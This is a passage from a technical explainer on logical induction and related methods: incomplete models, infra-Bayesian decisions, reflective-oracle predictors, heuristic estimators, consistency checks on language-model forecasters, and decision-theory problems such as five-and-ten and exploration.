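M is a *semimeasure* rather than a probability measure because it loses some probability at each step. It is *universal* because, up to a constant factor, it gives every string at least as much probability as any other semimeasure that a program can approach from below. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices of a logical inductor give every string at least as much probability as M does, again up to a constant factor.

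To compare them, take an endless supply of new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that can each be true or false and that the axioms don't mention. A string such as 101 corresponds to the sentence "b₁ is true, b₂ is false and b₃ is true", so every string x has a limiting price P∞(x). The inductor *dominates* the universal semimeasure, which means that there is a constant C > 0 such that

P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x) for every string x.

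If C is 1/1,024, the total log loss of the limiting prices exceeds M's by at most 10 bits on any sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues call the domination strict because M does not dominate the limiting prices for any constant: M gives the set of completions of Peano arithmetic probability 0, while the limiting prices give it positive probability. Since the limiting prices are coherent, they assign no probability to the sequence ending.

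Domination is a property of the limit, so an inductor's prices on a given day may be far worse than M's. It also bounds only the total loss over a whole sequence, and the even-bit example shows that a predictor can satisfy such a bound and still do badly on the part that has a pattern. The trader who bets on repeats is a more direct reason to expect good prices for the even bits.

### Sets of probability laws

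A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability law for the whole sequence. Kosoy replaces it with a set of laws. The incomplete model "every even bit repeats the one before" is the set of all laws under which this happens with probability 1. Some make the odd bits fair coin tosses, others make every odd bit a 1, and many are uncomputable. The model doesn't assign probabilities to these laws.

Kosoy requires the set to be *convex*, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The reason is easiest to see with bets. Suppose every law in a model gives a probability of at least 70% that the next bit is a 1, but the forecast is 50%. A gambler who pays 50 cents for a share worth $1 if the bit is a 1 has an expected gain of at least 20 cents under every law in the model, and doesn't need to know which law is true.

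If the model instead permits only probabilities of 10% and 90%, no bet corrects a forecast of 50%, the average of the two. Buying at 50 cents gains 40 cents on average if the probability is 90% and loses 40 cents on average if it is 10%, and selling does the reverse. For a forecast outside a suitable convex set of laws, a theorem of geometry guarantees a bet with a positive expected gain under every law in the set.

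Kosoy gives each incomplete model a group of gamblers who make such bets. They bet only when the expected gain is at least a fixed fraction of what they could lose, and they wait until their earlier bets are nearly settled. The forecaster pools the gamblers and limits their budgets, much as the logical induction algorithm does with traders. It then chooses a forecast that puts all its probability on the outcomes where the pool's bet pays most. The bet's fair price then equals its highest possible payoff, so the pool can't profit.

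The main theorem covers any finite or infinite list of incomplete models. For each list, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts approach every model that contains the true law, in the sense that the distance between forecast and model tends to 0 with probability 1. This holds even if the true law is far too complex for the forecaster to represent, or if an opponent chooses the odd bits after seeing the forecasts.

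The distance in the theorem is the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how much probability you would have to move, and how far, to turn one law into the other. Bits that have already appeared are no longer in doubt, so Kosoy rescales the distance as the sequence goes on. In the even-bit example, the distance between two continuations halves with each further bit on which they agree. The forecaster therefore becomes nearly certain that the next pair will match, and eventually also the pair a hundred places ahead. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will ever be nearly certain all future pairs will match. A Bayesian whose hypotheses include the true law can learn to forecast reliably arbitrarily far ahead.

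Kosoy notes that the even-bit example would be a special case of sleeping experts if only the next bit mattered. Incomplete models can also leave part of a single observation open. If each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, a model can predict that the next one will be odd without predicting whether it will be 1 or 3. Another model can specify that each of the symbols 0, 1 and 2 always has a probability of at least 10%. This is true of any process seen through a sensor that reports one of these three symbols at random 30% of the time.

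The theorem gives no rate of learning. Kosoy leaves computing time aside, and the proof shows that suitable forecasts exist but doesn't provide a program to find them. On these two points, the theorem requires less of its forecaster than logical induction does, but it handles data that no program generates.

### Choosing with a set of laws

An incomplete model doesn't always determine an action's expected payoff, because the laws in its set can give different values. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory from 2020, extends incomplete models from forecasting to decisions. Under this theory, an agent should evaluate each action by its expected payoff under the law in the set that is least favorable to that action, then choose the action with the highest such payoff.

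Suppose you know only that even bits repeat. Someone offers you a bet that wins $3 if the next odd bit is a 1 and loses $1 if it is a 0. You decline, because you would lose $1 under a law that makes the bit a 0. You do buy a share of "the next even bit will repeat" for 90 cents, because you gain 10 cents under every law in the set. A Bayesian who gives the odd bit a 50% chance of being a 1 would accept both bets and expect to gain $1 from the first. The cautious rule gives up that gain, but it protects you if the person offering the bet already knows the bit.

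Updating a set of probability distributions is harder than updating a single one. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, you win $1. If not, you hear only that it isn't yellow, and you win $1 if you correctly guess whether it is red or black. A plan to guess black wins on all 60 black and yellow balls, so its chance of winning is 2/3 whatever the proportion. A plan to guess red wins on the red and yellow balls, so its chance is only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. Guessing black is therefore the better plan if you compare plans by their worst case.

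Now you hear that the ball isn't yellow. If you condition each law separately, black might have no chance, because there may be no black balls, while red has a chance of at least 1/3. Under the cautious rule, you would now guess red and abandon your plan. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this reversal by also recording what you would have won under each law in the cases that didn't happen. If the urn contains no black balls, you had a 2/3 chance of winning with a yellow ball, and this counts towards the plan's value under that law. Guessing black is then still worth 2/3 in the worst case.

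### Copying the predictor where the model is silent

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) adds a missing hypothesis to Solomonoff's mixture. This hypothesis follows an incomplete model wherever the model makes a prediction and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. This works only if the hypotheses in the mixture have access to the predictor's forecasts.

Extra computing power alone doesn't help. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program halts. With an ordinary oracle, you could compute the forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture. But if the hypotheses can use the oracle too, you need a stronger oracle to compute the new mixture's forecasts.

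A *reflective oracle* answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Given a machine, the sequence so far and a number p, it reports whether the probability that the machine outputs a 1 next is above or below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This lets the oracle handle a machine that queries it about whether the machine's own probability of outputting a 1 is above 1/2, then outputs a 0 if the answer is "above" and a 1 if it is "below". The oracle gives each answer half the time, so the machine outputs a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is allowed. The price of the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" tends to 50 cents for a similar reason.

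If a machine might never answer, the oracle also assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1. Every hypothesis is then a proper probability law, with no probability left for the sequence ending. Kusum's predictor gives each law a weight of 1/2ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. A machine with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts to any accuracy, so the laws given weight include one that copies those forecasts.

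For the even-bit sequence, the *comparison hypothesis* gives each even bit probability 1 if it repeats and copies the predictor on the odd bits. On odd bits the two have the same loss, which cancels out as it does for a sleeping expert. On even bits the comparison hypothesis loses nothing. The predictor's total log loss on all the even bits, however many there are, is therefore at most

K + C bits,

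where K is the length of the shortest program that builds the comparison hypothesis from the predictor's forecasts, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the pattern. If K + C were 20, the predictor could give a probability of 50% or less to at most 20 of the repeats, and 90% or less to at most 131. This holds for every choice of odd bits.

Kusum extends the argument to models that say only that the probability of a 1 lies in some interval. A program must be able to compute the ends of the interval from the sequence so far. For a sensor that reports a random bit 20% of the time, the interval is always 10% to 90%. The comparison hypothesis moves the predictor's forecast to the nearest permitted value, so a forecast of 95% becomes 90%. The true probability is at most 90%, so the adjusted forecast has a lower expected loss. Since the predictor can't fall far behind the comparison hypothesis,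 its own forecasts can't stay far outside the interval. If dₙ is the distance from the nth forecast to the interval, then under every law that fits the model,

2 × (expected value of d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes the two ends of the interval. If K + C were 20, the average number of times the predictor missed the interval by more than 10 percentage points would be at most 693. The distance between the prediction and the interval also tends to 0 with probability 1.

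If both ends of the interval are equal, the model gives an exact probability wherever it makes a prediction. The predictor therefore learns patterns that hold only with a certain probability, such as "each even bit repeats the one before 80% of the time". Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the normalized Solomonoff predictor also learns such patterns, and that question is still open. Kusum also proves a version for events in the next m bits, with a limit on the total error that grows slightly faster than m. The same technique shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, because it receives each bit before predicting the next.

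The drawback is that Kusum's predictor needs a reflective oracle. No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, although for some of these oracles a program can approach them in the limit. MIRI points out that reasoners built on such oracles have unlimited processing power and so know every consequence of their beliefs. Kusum's predictor is therefore certain of the 87,653rd digit of π. It can leave open what the world will do next, but it has no use for assigning a probability to a mathematical statement before proving it.

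### What each method gives up

The methods differ in what they can leave open and in what they need to do it:

| Method | Can a program compute the forecasts? | Known limit on errors | What a model or trader may leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized Solomonoff predictor | Only in the limit | None | Every bit on which a computable rule abstains |
| Finite list of sleeping experts | Yes, if each expert is computable | Total log loss relative to an expert, set by its starting weight | Every round an expert sits out |
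| Logical inductor | Yes, one day at a time | No useful deadline | Every sentence a trader doesn't trade |
| Kosoy's forecaster | The proof gives no program | None | Anything on which the laws in a convex set differ |
| Kusum's predictor | Only with a reflective oracle | Total error, set by the length of the model's description | Any bit, or any probability within a computable interval |

For the even-bit sequence alone, the sleeping experts are clearly the best choice, because a small computer can run them and they learn the repeats within a few rounds. But someone has to include an expert that predicts that even bits repeat. The other methods don't need this, because they cover all patterns of some broad kind or, in Kosoy's case, any countable list of models. Among these methods, Kusum's has the most informative limits on error, but those limits assume a machine that nobody can build.

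The logical inductor is the only method in the table that covers every pattern an efficient trader can exploit and runs as an ordinary program. It is also the only one designed for a reasoner that doesn't yet know what its own beliefs imply. The tradeoff is that it may take an arbitrarily long, though finite, time to learn that the even bits repeat.

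## What does the method cost, and could a cheaper one keep its guarantees?

A logical inductor needs an enormous amount of computation to set each day's prices, and nobody can say in advance how many days will pass before a given price is reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues write that they chose their definitions to make the theory clear, even though this made the method less efficient. They give no running time for their algorithm because the running time depends heavily on the order in which the program lists the traders and the candidate prices, and they don't specify that order.

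### Where the time goes

Suppose the pooled trader trades in ten sentences today. The algorithm looks for safe prices by testing one belief state after another. Even if it tried only whole-cent prices, there would be 101¹⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰, and testing them at a billion per second could take 3,500 years. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the gain the algorithm allows the pool halves every day.

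Testing a single set of prices takes much less computation. The pool's gain has to stay within the allowance in every world, including worlds that break the rules of logic, so the algorithm can pick the truth value that is best for the pool for each sentence separately, which takes ten small calculations for ten sentences.

This shortcut fails for the traders' budgets, which depend only on plausible worlds. A trader who has bought φ and sold "φ and ψ" would lose the most if φ were false and "φ and ψ" were true, but no plausible world is like that. The direct method goes through every combination of true and false. Each additional sentence can double the number of combinations, so sixty sentences can have about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. Even deciding whether any combination fits a given list of rules is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. The algorithm also needs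 a separate scaling factor for each budget of each trader. With 100 traders who could each have lost up to $1,000, it needs about 100,000 factors.

The algorithm must also run the traders' programs. Its list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, including n¹⁰⁰ steps. If a program with that limit is in the pool on day 10, it runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps unless it stops earlier. The pool gains one trader every day, and no trader is permanently removed, because each has copies with larger budgets.

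Useful traders may also join very late. The kth trader on the list joins on day k. There are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ programs that are 50 bits long, which is about the length of six characters of text. If the list orders programs by length and each day takes one second, it will take more than 35 million years for all of these to join. You could put a few favorite traders first, but most would still join late.

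The algorithm uses all this computation to work on every question at once. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to direct it towards one sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, by having it concentrate on sentences that might imply or refute that one.

### Why no day is late enough

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor over a theory that can describe programs has a computable formula for how long its prices take to settle, however it is implemented. The formula would take a theorem and a margin, such as 5 cents, and give a day after which the theorem's price is always within that margin of a dollar. Someone with 1,000 days of computation therefore cannot use such a formula to check whether that is enough.

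To see why, suppose a program could compute the day f(φ, ε) for every sentence φ and margin ε. If φ is a theorem, its price must stay above 1 − ε after that day. You could then find out whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

- one looks for a proof of φ,
- the other looks for a margin ε and a day after f(φ, ε) on which φ costs 1 − ε or less.

If φ is a theorem, only the search for a proof can succeed. If it isn't, its price settles below a dollar and the other search succeeds. For example, if the price settles at 90 cents, that search can succeed with a margin of 5 cents. One of the searches always ends, so a program that ran both could decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible for theories like Peano arithmetic.

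Each theorem still has some day after which its price stays close to a dollar. But if a sentence is priced at 97 cents on day 1,000, you can't tell in general whether its price will rise to a dollar, settle at 97 cents, or soon fall sharply.

The guarantees for lists of sentences hold "once n is large enough", which gives no date either. But the algorithm limits how much each trader can win. For example, the patient trader buys a theorem for less than 90 cents and waits for the proof before buying another. It never risks a whole dollar, so a budget of $1 is enough. If it is tenth on the list of traders, its winnings are limited to 3 × 2¹¹ dollars, or $6,144. It gains at least 10 cents per purchase, so it can make at most about 61,000 purchases.

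You can't tell from this number when the last purchase will happen, because the proofs may take longer and longer to arrive, and the market can underprice many more theorems while the trader waits. Logical inductors in general don't have even this limit. If you replace a logical inductor's prices on the first 1,000 days with random numbers, it is still a logical inductor, so the criterion alone doesn't constrain any price you will see.

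### An inductor has to be slower than its traders

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days its prices take to converge. They leave the size of this trade-off as an open problem.

An inductor has to be slower than its traders, which run in polynomial time. If a program could compute the inductor's prices in polynomial time, a trader could use it to find the price of the earlier sentence χₙ, "χₙ costs less than 50 cents on day n", before placing its order. The trader would buy one share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The rule against orders that jump wouldn't stop it, because the order it submitted would be a fixed number. It would be right every time and gain at least 50 cents on each trade. If it waited for each sentence to be settled before trading the next, it would never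 have more than 50 cents at risk, so it would exploit the market.

No program can compute the prices of a logical inductor in polynomial time, at least if the theory can describe programs. The algorithm is slow partly because it uses brute-force search, but a better search could not make it as fast as its traders, which run in polynomial time.

A narrower class of traders lowers this minimum, which is why the "dumber" inductors mentioned earlier can run faster. If traders had only a fixed multiple of n² steps on day n, the inductor would need somewhat more steps than that, and an ordinary computer could run it for a long time.

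In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues suggested that a practical version might use a collection of very fast traders on a limited subject and find approximately stable prices with a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. They said that whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns "remains to be tested". They were hopeful because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, yet practical methods that similarly combine many experts often predict well. This is only an analogy, since those methods predict data and don't have to keep thousands of related sentences consistent.

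We can at least calculate what a small market would guarantee. Suppose it has 1,000 traders with equal weights and a budget of $1 each, and the price search always stays within its allowances. The pool gains less than $1, and the other traders' losses reduce its worth by less than $1. If X is one trader's winnings, then

X / 1,000 − 1 < 1,

so X is less than $2,000. A trader who gains 10 cents from each mistake can therefore profit from fewer than 20,000 mistakes, starting on the first day. This is a real guarantee for a fixed budget, but it covers only the mistakes that one of the 1,000 traders can find. Someone has to choose good traders in advance, as with the finite list of sleeping experts.

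### Simple traders first

One could also narrow the class of traders by simplicity, measured for example by the length of a trader's shortest program. One could list the simplest traders first or leave out complicated ones.

Listing simple traders first makes them join earlier and gives them more weight, but it doesn't remove the others. Suppose a complicated trader has a weight of 1/2⁴⁰ and gains $1 every day before weighting. It adds less than a trillionth of a dollar a day to the pool's worth, but this adds up to a dollar after about 1.1 trillion days and keeps growing. If the algorithm ignored this trader for its tiny weight, the proof would no longer rule out the trader exploiting the market. The algorithm therefore has to simulate even a trader with almost no influence on today's prices, which takes as much computation as simulating an influential one.

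Leaving out all programs above a certain length saves computation, because only finitely many remain, but it can invalidate the proof that the reasoner learns a list of theorems. That proof uses a trader that contains the program for writing out the list. If the list is about the outputs of a program with 10,000 lines of code, a trader with a 50-bit program can't contain that code, so the proof no longer applies. A short trader that searches through many lists at once might restore part of the guarantee, but that would need a new proof.

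A short program, such as one that computes the digits of π, can take a long time to run, so limiting the traders' running time seems more promising than limiting their length.

### Estimates from a set of arguments

Someone who needs an estimate today may prefer to give up long-run guarantees. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask for a *heuristic estimator*, an efficient program that takes a statement and a set of arguments about it and returns a probability. It always gives its best guess, even before receiving any arguments, whereas a program that checks proofs can answer "proved", "disproved" or "don't know".

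Such arguments are common in number theory. For example, you can use one to estimate how many pairs of primes below one million differ by two. A random number in this range has about a 1/ln(1,000,000), or 7.2%, chance of being prime. If you treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, the chance that both are true is about 0.52%, which gives about 5,200 pairs. The *presumption of independence* is the rule that you may multiply probabilities in this way until you notice a connection between the events.

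Whether x is prime and whether x + 2 is prime are related in several ways. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles the estimate to about 10,500. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter, and the corrections for larger primes bring it down to about 6,900. The actual number is 8,169, and most of the remaining gap is because smaller numbers are more often prime.

The same reasoning fails completely for pairs of primes that differ by one. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one number in each pair is even, but the reasoning also predicts about 5,200 pairs below one million and, with probability 1, infinitely many in total. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure how much the answer might vary by chance and leave out the possibility that you have overlooked a connection.

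They think such arguments are available for most open problems in number theory. They randomly sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field and estimated that they could find a convincing argument for more than 75%. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal standard it is hard to tell how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

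They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- For every proof that a quantity is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
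- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

An estimator can easily break these rules. One simple estimator takes the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds that anyone has proved. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the products must add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0.

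A logical inductor doesn't meet these requirements either. Its prices for related sentences need to be consistent with each other only in the long run, they may depend on the order in which theorems arrive, and you can't give it an argument and get a revised price. With these weaker requirements, Garrabrant and colleagues can prove that their algorithm exists and that its prices are calibrated in the sense described earlier. Christiano and colleagues don't require calibration or expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. In the primes example, correcting for odd numbers moves the estimate from 5,200 to 10,500, further from the fully corrected 6,900.

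In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they had defined two of the properties, those about irrelevant arguments and independence, only informally. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it can tell that its estimates of some kind of quantity are 5 too low on average, it should already have raised them by 5. Logical inductors have a similar property, which has been proved: they expect no net change in their prices. The paper also states a "no-coincidence principle", that for every mathematical expression there is a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. Without something like this principle, an estimator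 could follow every rule and still lack the argument it needs.

### Arbitrage tests for language models

Checking a finite set of forecasts for inconsistencies also uses the market idea, but takes much less computation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies such checks to language models that predict real events. The method tests existing forecasters rather than building a logical inductor, and it has no growing list of theorems and no guarantee that forecasts improve over time. Its advantage is that you can score a forecast about 2028 today, before the outcome is known.

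They measure an inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. That profit normally depends on the stakes, so they fix the stakes with a standard automated market. Anyone who moves the probability of an event from p to q receives ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss.

Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and also 60% to the event not happening. A trader moves both probabilities to 50%. If the event happens, the trader loses about 18 cents on the first move and gains about 22 cents on the second. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains about 22 cents on the first and loses about 18 cents on the second. Either way, the profit is about 4 cents. Forecasts of 50% and 60% would guarantee a profit of about 1 cent, the smallest that Paleka and colleagues count as a violation. Smaller profits may be noise,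 since a model's answers vary slightly from one run to the next.

They apply ten checks, each to 200 sets of related questions from prediction websites and 300 from news articles. The model answers each question separately. The table gives results for five of the checks. The middle column is the share of sets on which OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check. The last column is the correlation, across the tested forecasters, between inconsistency and the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

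| Consistent forecasts satisfy | o1-mini failures (websites / news) | Correlation with Brier score (websites / news) |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Same probability for a rephrased question | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |

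A low Brier score is good, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Of these five checks, the one on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best. A longer version, which chains two conditional probabilities to get P(A and B and C), did about as well, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.75. With all ten checks combined, the correlation was 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions. Error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The combined measure therefore predicted accuracy only slightly better than a measure of general capability did, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. They also tested only a small selection of models, all from 2024.

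They then tried to improve a forecaster by removing its inconsistencies. Their program asks GPT-4o mini a question together with related ones, finds the consistent probabilities a trader would use to profit from its inconsistent answers, and returns the corrected probability. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

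A forecaster that answers 50% to every question, for example, passes the checks on negations and rephrased questions, yet it has learned nothing about the world. A logical inductor can't answer this way forever, because some of its traders bet on patterns in the answers. Paleka and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which a second program looks for new checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. They have also released 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028. Researchers can test any model's consistency on these questions now, but they can't measure its accuracy until the events are decided.

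## Can an agent that models only part of its world act on such beliefs?

Acting on a logical inductor's prices creates a new difficulty, because an agent's choices determine which of its beliefs it gets to check. If the agent never tries an option, it may never find out that its beliefs about that option were wrong.

### An agent inside its own world

MIRI contrasts an agent that is larger than its environment with one that is part of it. The larger agent can hold an exact model of the environment, consider every other way the environment might be, and think through the consequences of every action. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which is much larger than its environment and uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict what will follow each action.

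An *embedded agent*, which is part of its environment, can't model every detail of that environment. Such a model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. The agent's model of itself alone would have to be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room to model the rest of the world.

More memory wouldn't help if the world reacts to the model. MIRI gives the example of drawing a map of a road still under construction. If the builders look at the map and always choose a different route, no map can be right.

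Logical induction addresses two parts of this difficulty. It assigns probabilities to consequences that the agent hasn't had time to work out, and it lets the agent have beliefs about its own beliefs without contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that it could also handle observations. Some basic sentences could stand for the bits of a webcam image and others for claims of arithmetic, so that one inductor would learn from both camera and proofs. They leave the details to later work.

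Other parts of the problem remain open. People get by with rough models built from objects like tables and chairs, and switch to more detailed models when they need to. Logical induction doesn't explain when to switch, or how to translate between models that partly contradict each other. It also doesn't explain how an agent should connect a description of the universe from outside with what it sees from inside.

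### Choosing what to think about

A limited agent also has to decide which calculations are worth doing. Suppose a ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if a certain program outputs 1, which you think is 50% likely. If you buy the ticket now, your expected gain is $1. If you run the program first, you will buy the ticket only if it wins, so your expected gain is 0.5 × $6 = $3. Running the program is therefore worth $2. If the computing time costs more than that, it is better to buy the ticket without checking.

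A logical inductor could supply the 50%, but it doesn't make this comparison. Garrabrant and colleagues think a good method should work on the claims that matter for a decision, and only until the right choice is clear. They say their algorithm doesn't do this because it doesn't select which claims to work on. They speculate that a separate program could direct the computation. It would use a partly trained inductor to predict which facts are likely to bear on a question, and would sometimes train the inductor further.

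The problem is much older than logical induction. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) traces it to I. J. Good, who in 1971 distinguished perfect rationality from a "type II" rationality that takes into account the time and computation that thinking takes. The paper also discusses Herbert Simon's proposal that an agent should stop thinking once it finds an option that meets a preset standard. Russell and Subramanian's own criterion is *bounded optimality*. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Under this criterion, the designer, rather than the agent, has to work out how the agent should think.

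### The five-and-ten problem

Now suppose the agent has finished thinking and only has to choose between taking $5 and taking $10. It uses a logical inductor to estimate how much money it will get if it takes each option, and it picks the option with the higher estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that this agent may take the $5 every time.

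The estimates are conditional, so they depend on bets that are void if the condition turns out false. Garrabrant constructs an inductor in which one trader starts with most of the wealth. This trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent's estimates are therefore $5 and $0, and it takes the $5. The first bet is correct and the second is void, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. A trader that bets that taking the $10 pays $10 can't profit, because its bets on that option are void too.

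The inductor need not correct its mistaken belief about taking the $10, even though the theory can prove that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10. The inductor also learns that the agent always takes the $5, so the price of "the agent takes the $10" falls towards 0. Suppose this sentence costs 0.1 cents, while "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" costs 0.001 cents. The two prices should be equal, and they differ by less than a tenth of a cent, but their ratio implies that the agent has only a 1% chance of getting $10 if it takes the $10.

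This is a worst case, because it needs a misleading trader with a large head start. The logical induction criterion permits the failure but doesn't make it inevitable, since listing the traders in a different order could prevent it.

In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat says this particular example can be repaired by requiring the prices to obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day, and requiring everything already proved to have a price of $1. The two prices above would then be equal, and the agent would take the $10. Eisenstat thinks the example illustrates harder cases, in which the agent can't prove what an action leads to and has to generalize from experience.

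One could also deny that the agent is making a mistake. On this view, the order of the traders expresses a preference for the $5, and a goal that ranks $10 above $5 doesn't describe this agent. Many orders produce a logical inductor, so the order could give each agent something like a character. Anyone who wanted an agent that takes the $10 could change the order.

This fits the agent's behavior, but it doesn't distinguish wanting the $5 from being wrong about the $10. If the agent took the $10 by accident, the misleading trader would lose its bet. After enough accidents the trader would run out of money, and the agent would switch to the $10. Someone who really preferred $5 would not change their mind after receiving $10. A defender could reply that a preference is only a summary of what an agent does, in which case the agent prefers the $5 until it switches.

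### Exploration and its costs

The usual remedy is *exploration*, which means sometimes taking an action to see what happens. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action to which its inductor assigns a probability below, say, 1%. Assigning a probability below 1% to "the agent takes the $5" would therefore make that sentence true, so a logical inductor can't keep the probability that low. The agent therefore explores on days that its inductor can't predict.

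The misleading trader now loses money whenever the agent explores the $10, and the agent learns to take the $10. It still sometimes takes the $5, but the share of days when it does keeps returning to about 1% or less.

A commenter on the post suggested that it would be safer to give extra money to traders who keep the price of every action above 1 cent. The agent would then regard each action as possible without having to take it. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't work, because bets about an action stay void until the agent takes it.

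Real exploration can be dangerous. An agent that explores 1% of the time runs about ten experiments in 1,000 decisions, and any of them could be disastrous.

Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. An agent that takes an action to explore may get a different result from one that takes it deliberately, especially if others predict its behavior. Suppose the agent gets an extra $100 multiplied by the probability that its own inductor gives to its taking the $5:

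| What the agent usually does | Reward for taking the $5 | Reward for taking the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 (probability 99%) | $104 | $109 |
| Takes the $10 (probability 1% for the $5) | $6 | $11 |

In both rows, taking the $10 pays $5 more, so the agent learns to take it and ends up with $11 a day instead of $104. The agent can't discover the advantage of usually taking the $5 by exploring. The inductor can't predict on which days the agent will explore, so it makes the same prediction whichever action the agent tries.

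This is a version of *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor rewards people for being likely to turn down some extra money. Philosophers disagree about the right choice. Some would defend the agent, because on any given day the prediction is already fixed and the $10 is worth more. But an agent that could choose its habits in advance would make a habit of taking the $5.

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises when the agent knows something that the predictor doesn't. Suppose the agent sees a coin toss and then takes $5 or $10. If the coin lands heads, the agent also gets $100 if a very good predictor thinks it would have taken the $5 after tails. After tails, the agent has nothing to gain from taking the $5, so it takes the $10. The predictor predicts this, so the agent gets $10 however the coin lands. If the agent had committed beforehand to taking the $5 after tails and the $10 after heads,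 it would have received $5 or $110, an average of $57.50.

A Bayesian agent can solve this by following the plan that was best under its *prior*, the probabilities it had before seeing the coin. Garrabrant knows of no way to do this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from updating a fixed prior. He compares the problem to poker, where players do better if their actions don't reveal their cards.

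### Promises that the agent has to test

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from decisions instead of beliefs about sentences. Its agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems, each with a finite list of options. The agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

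The agent gets advice from *hypotheses*. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. It can stay out of a round by promising 0, much as a trader can ignore sentences outside its specialty. An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions.

The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. The average of

estimate − reward

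over the first T rounds must have no positive limit as T grows.

The second condition applies to every hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often. The agent may reject such a hypothesis only if it has tested it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record on these tests is the sum of

reward − promise,

and this sum must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

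These conditions rule out always taking the $5. Let the $5 be a reward of 0.5 and the $10 a reward of 1, and suppose the agent always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises 1. This promise exceeds the agent's estimate in every round, so the agent has to test the hypothesis. Each test yields a reward of exactly 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent has no grounds for rejecting it. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, which requires taking the $10 almost all the time.

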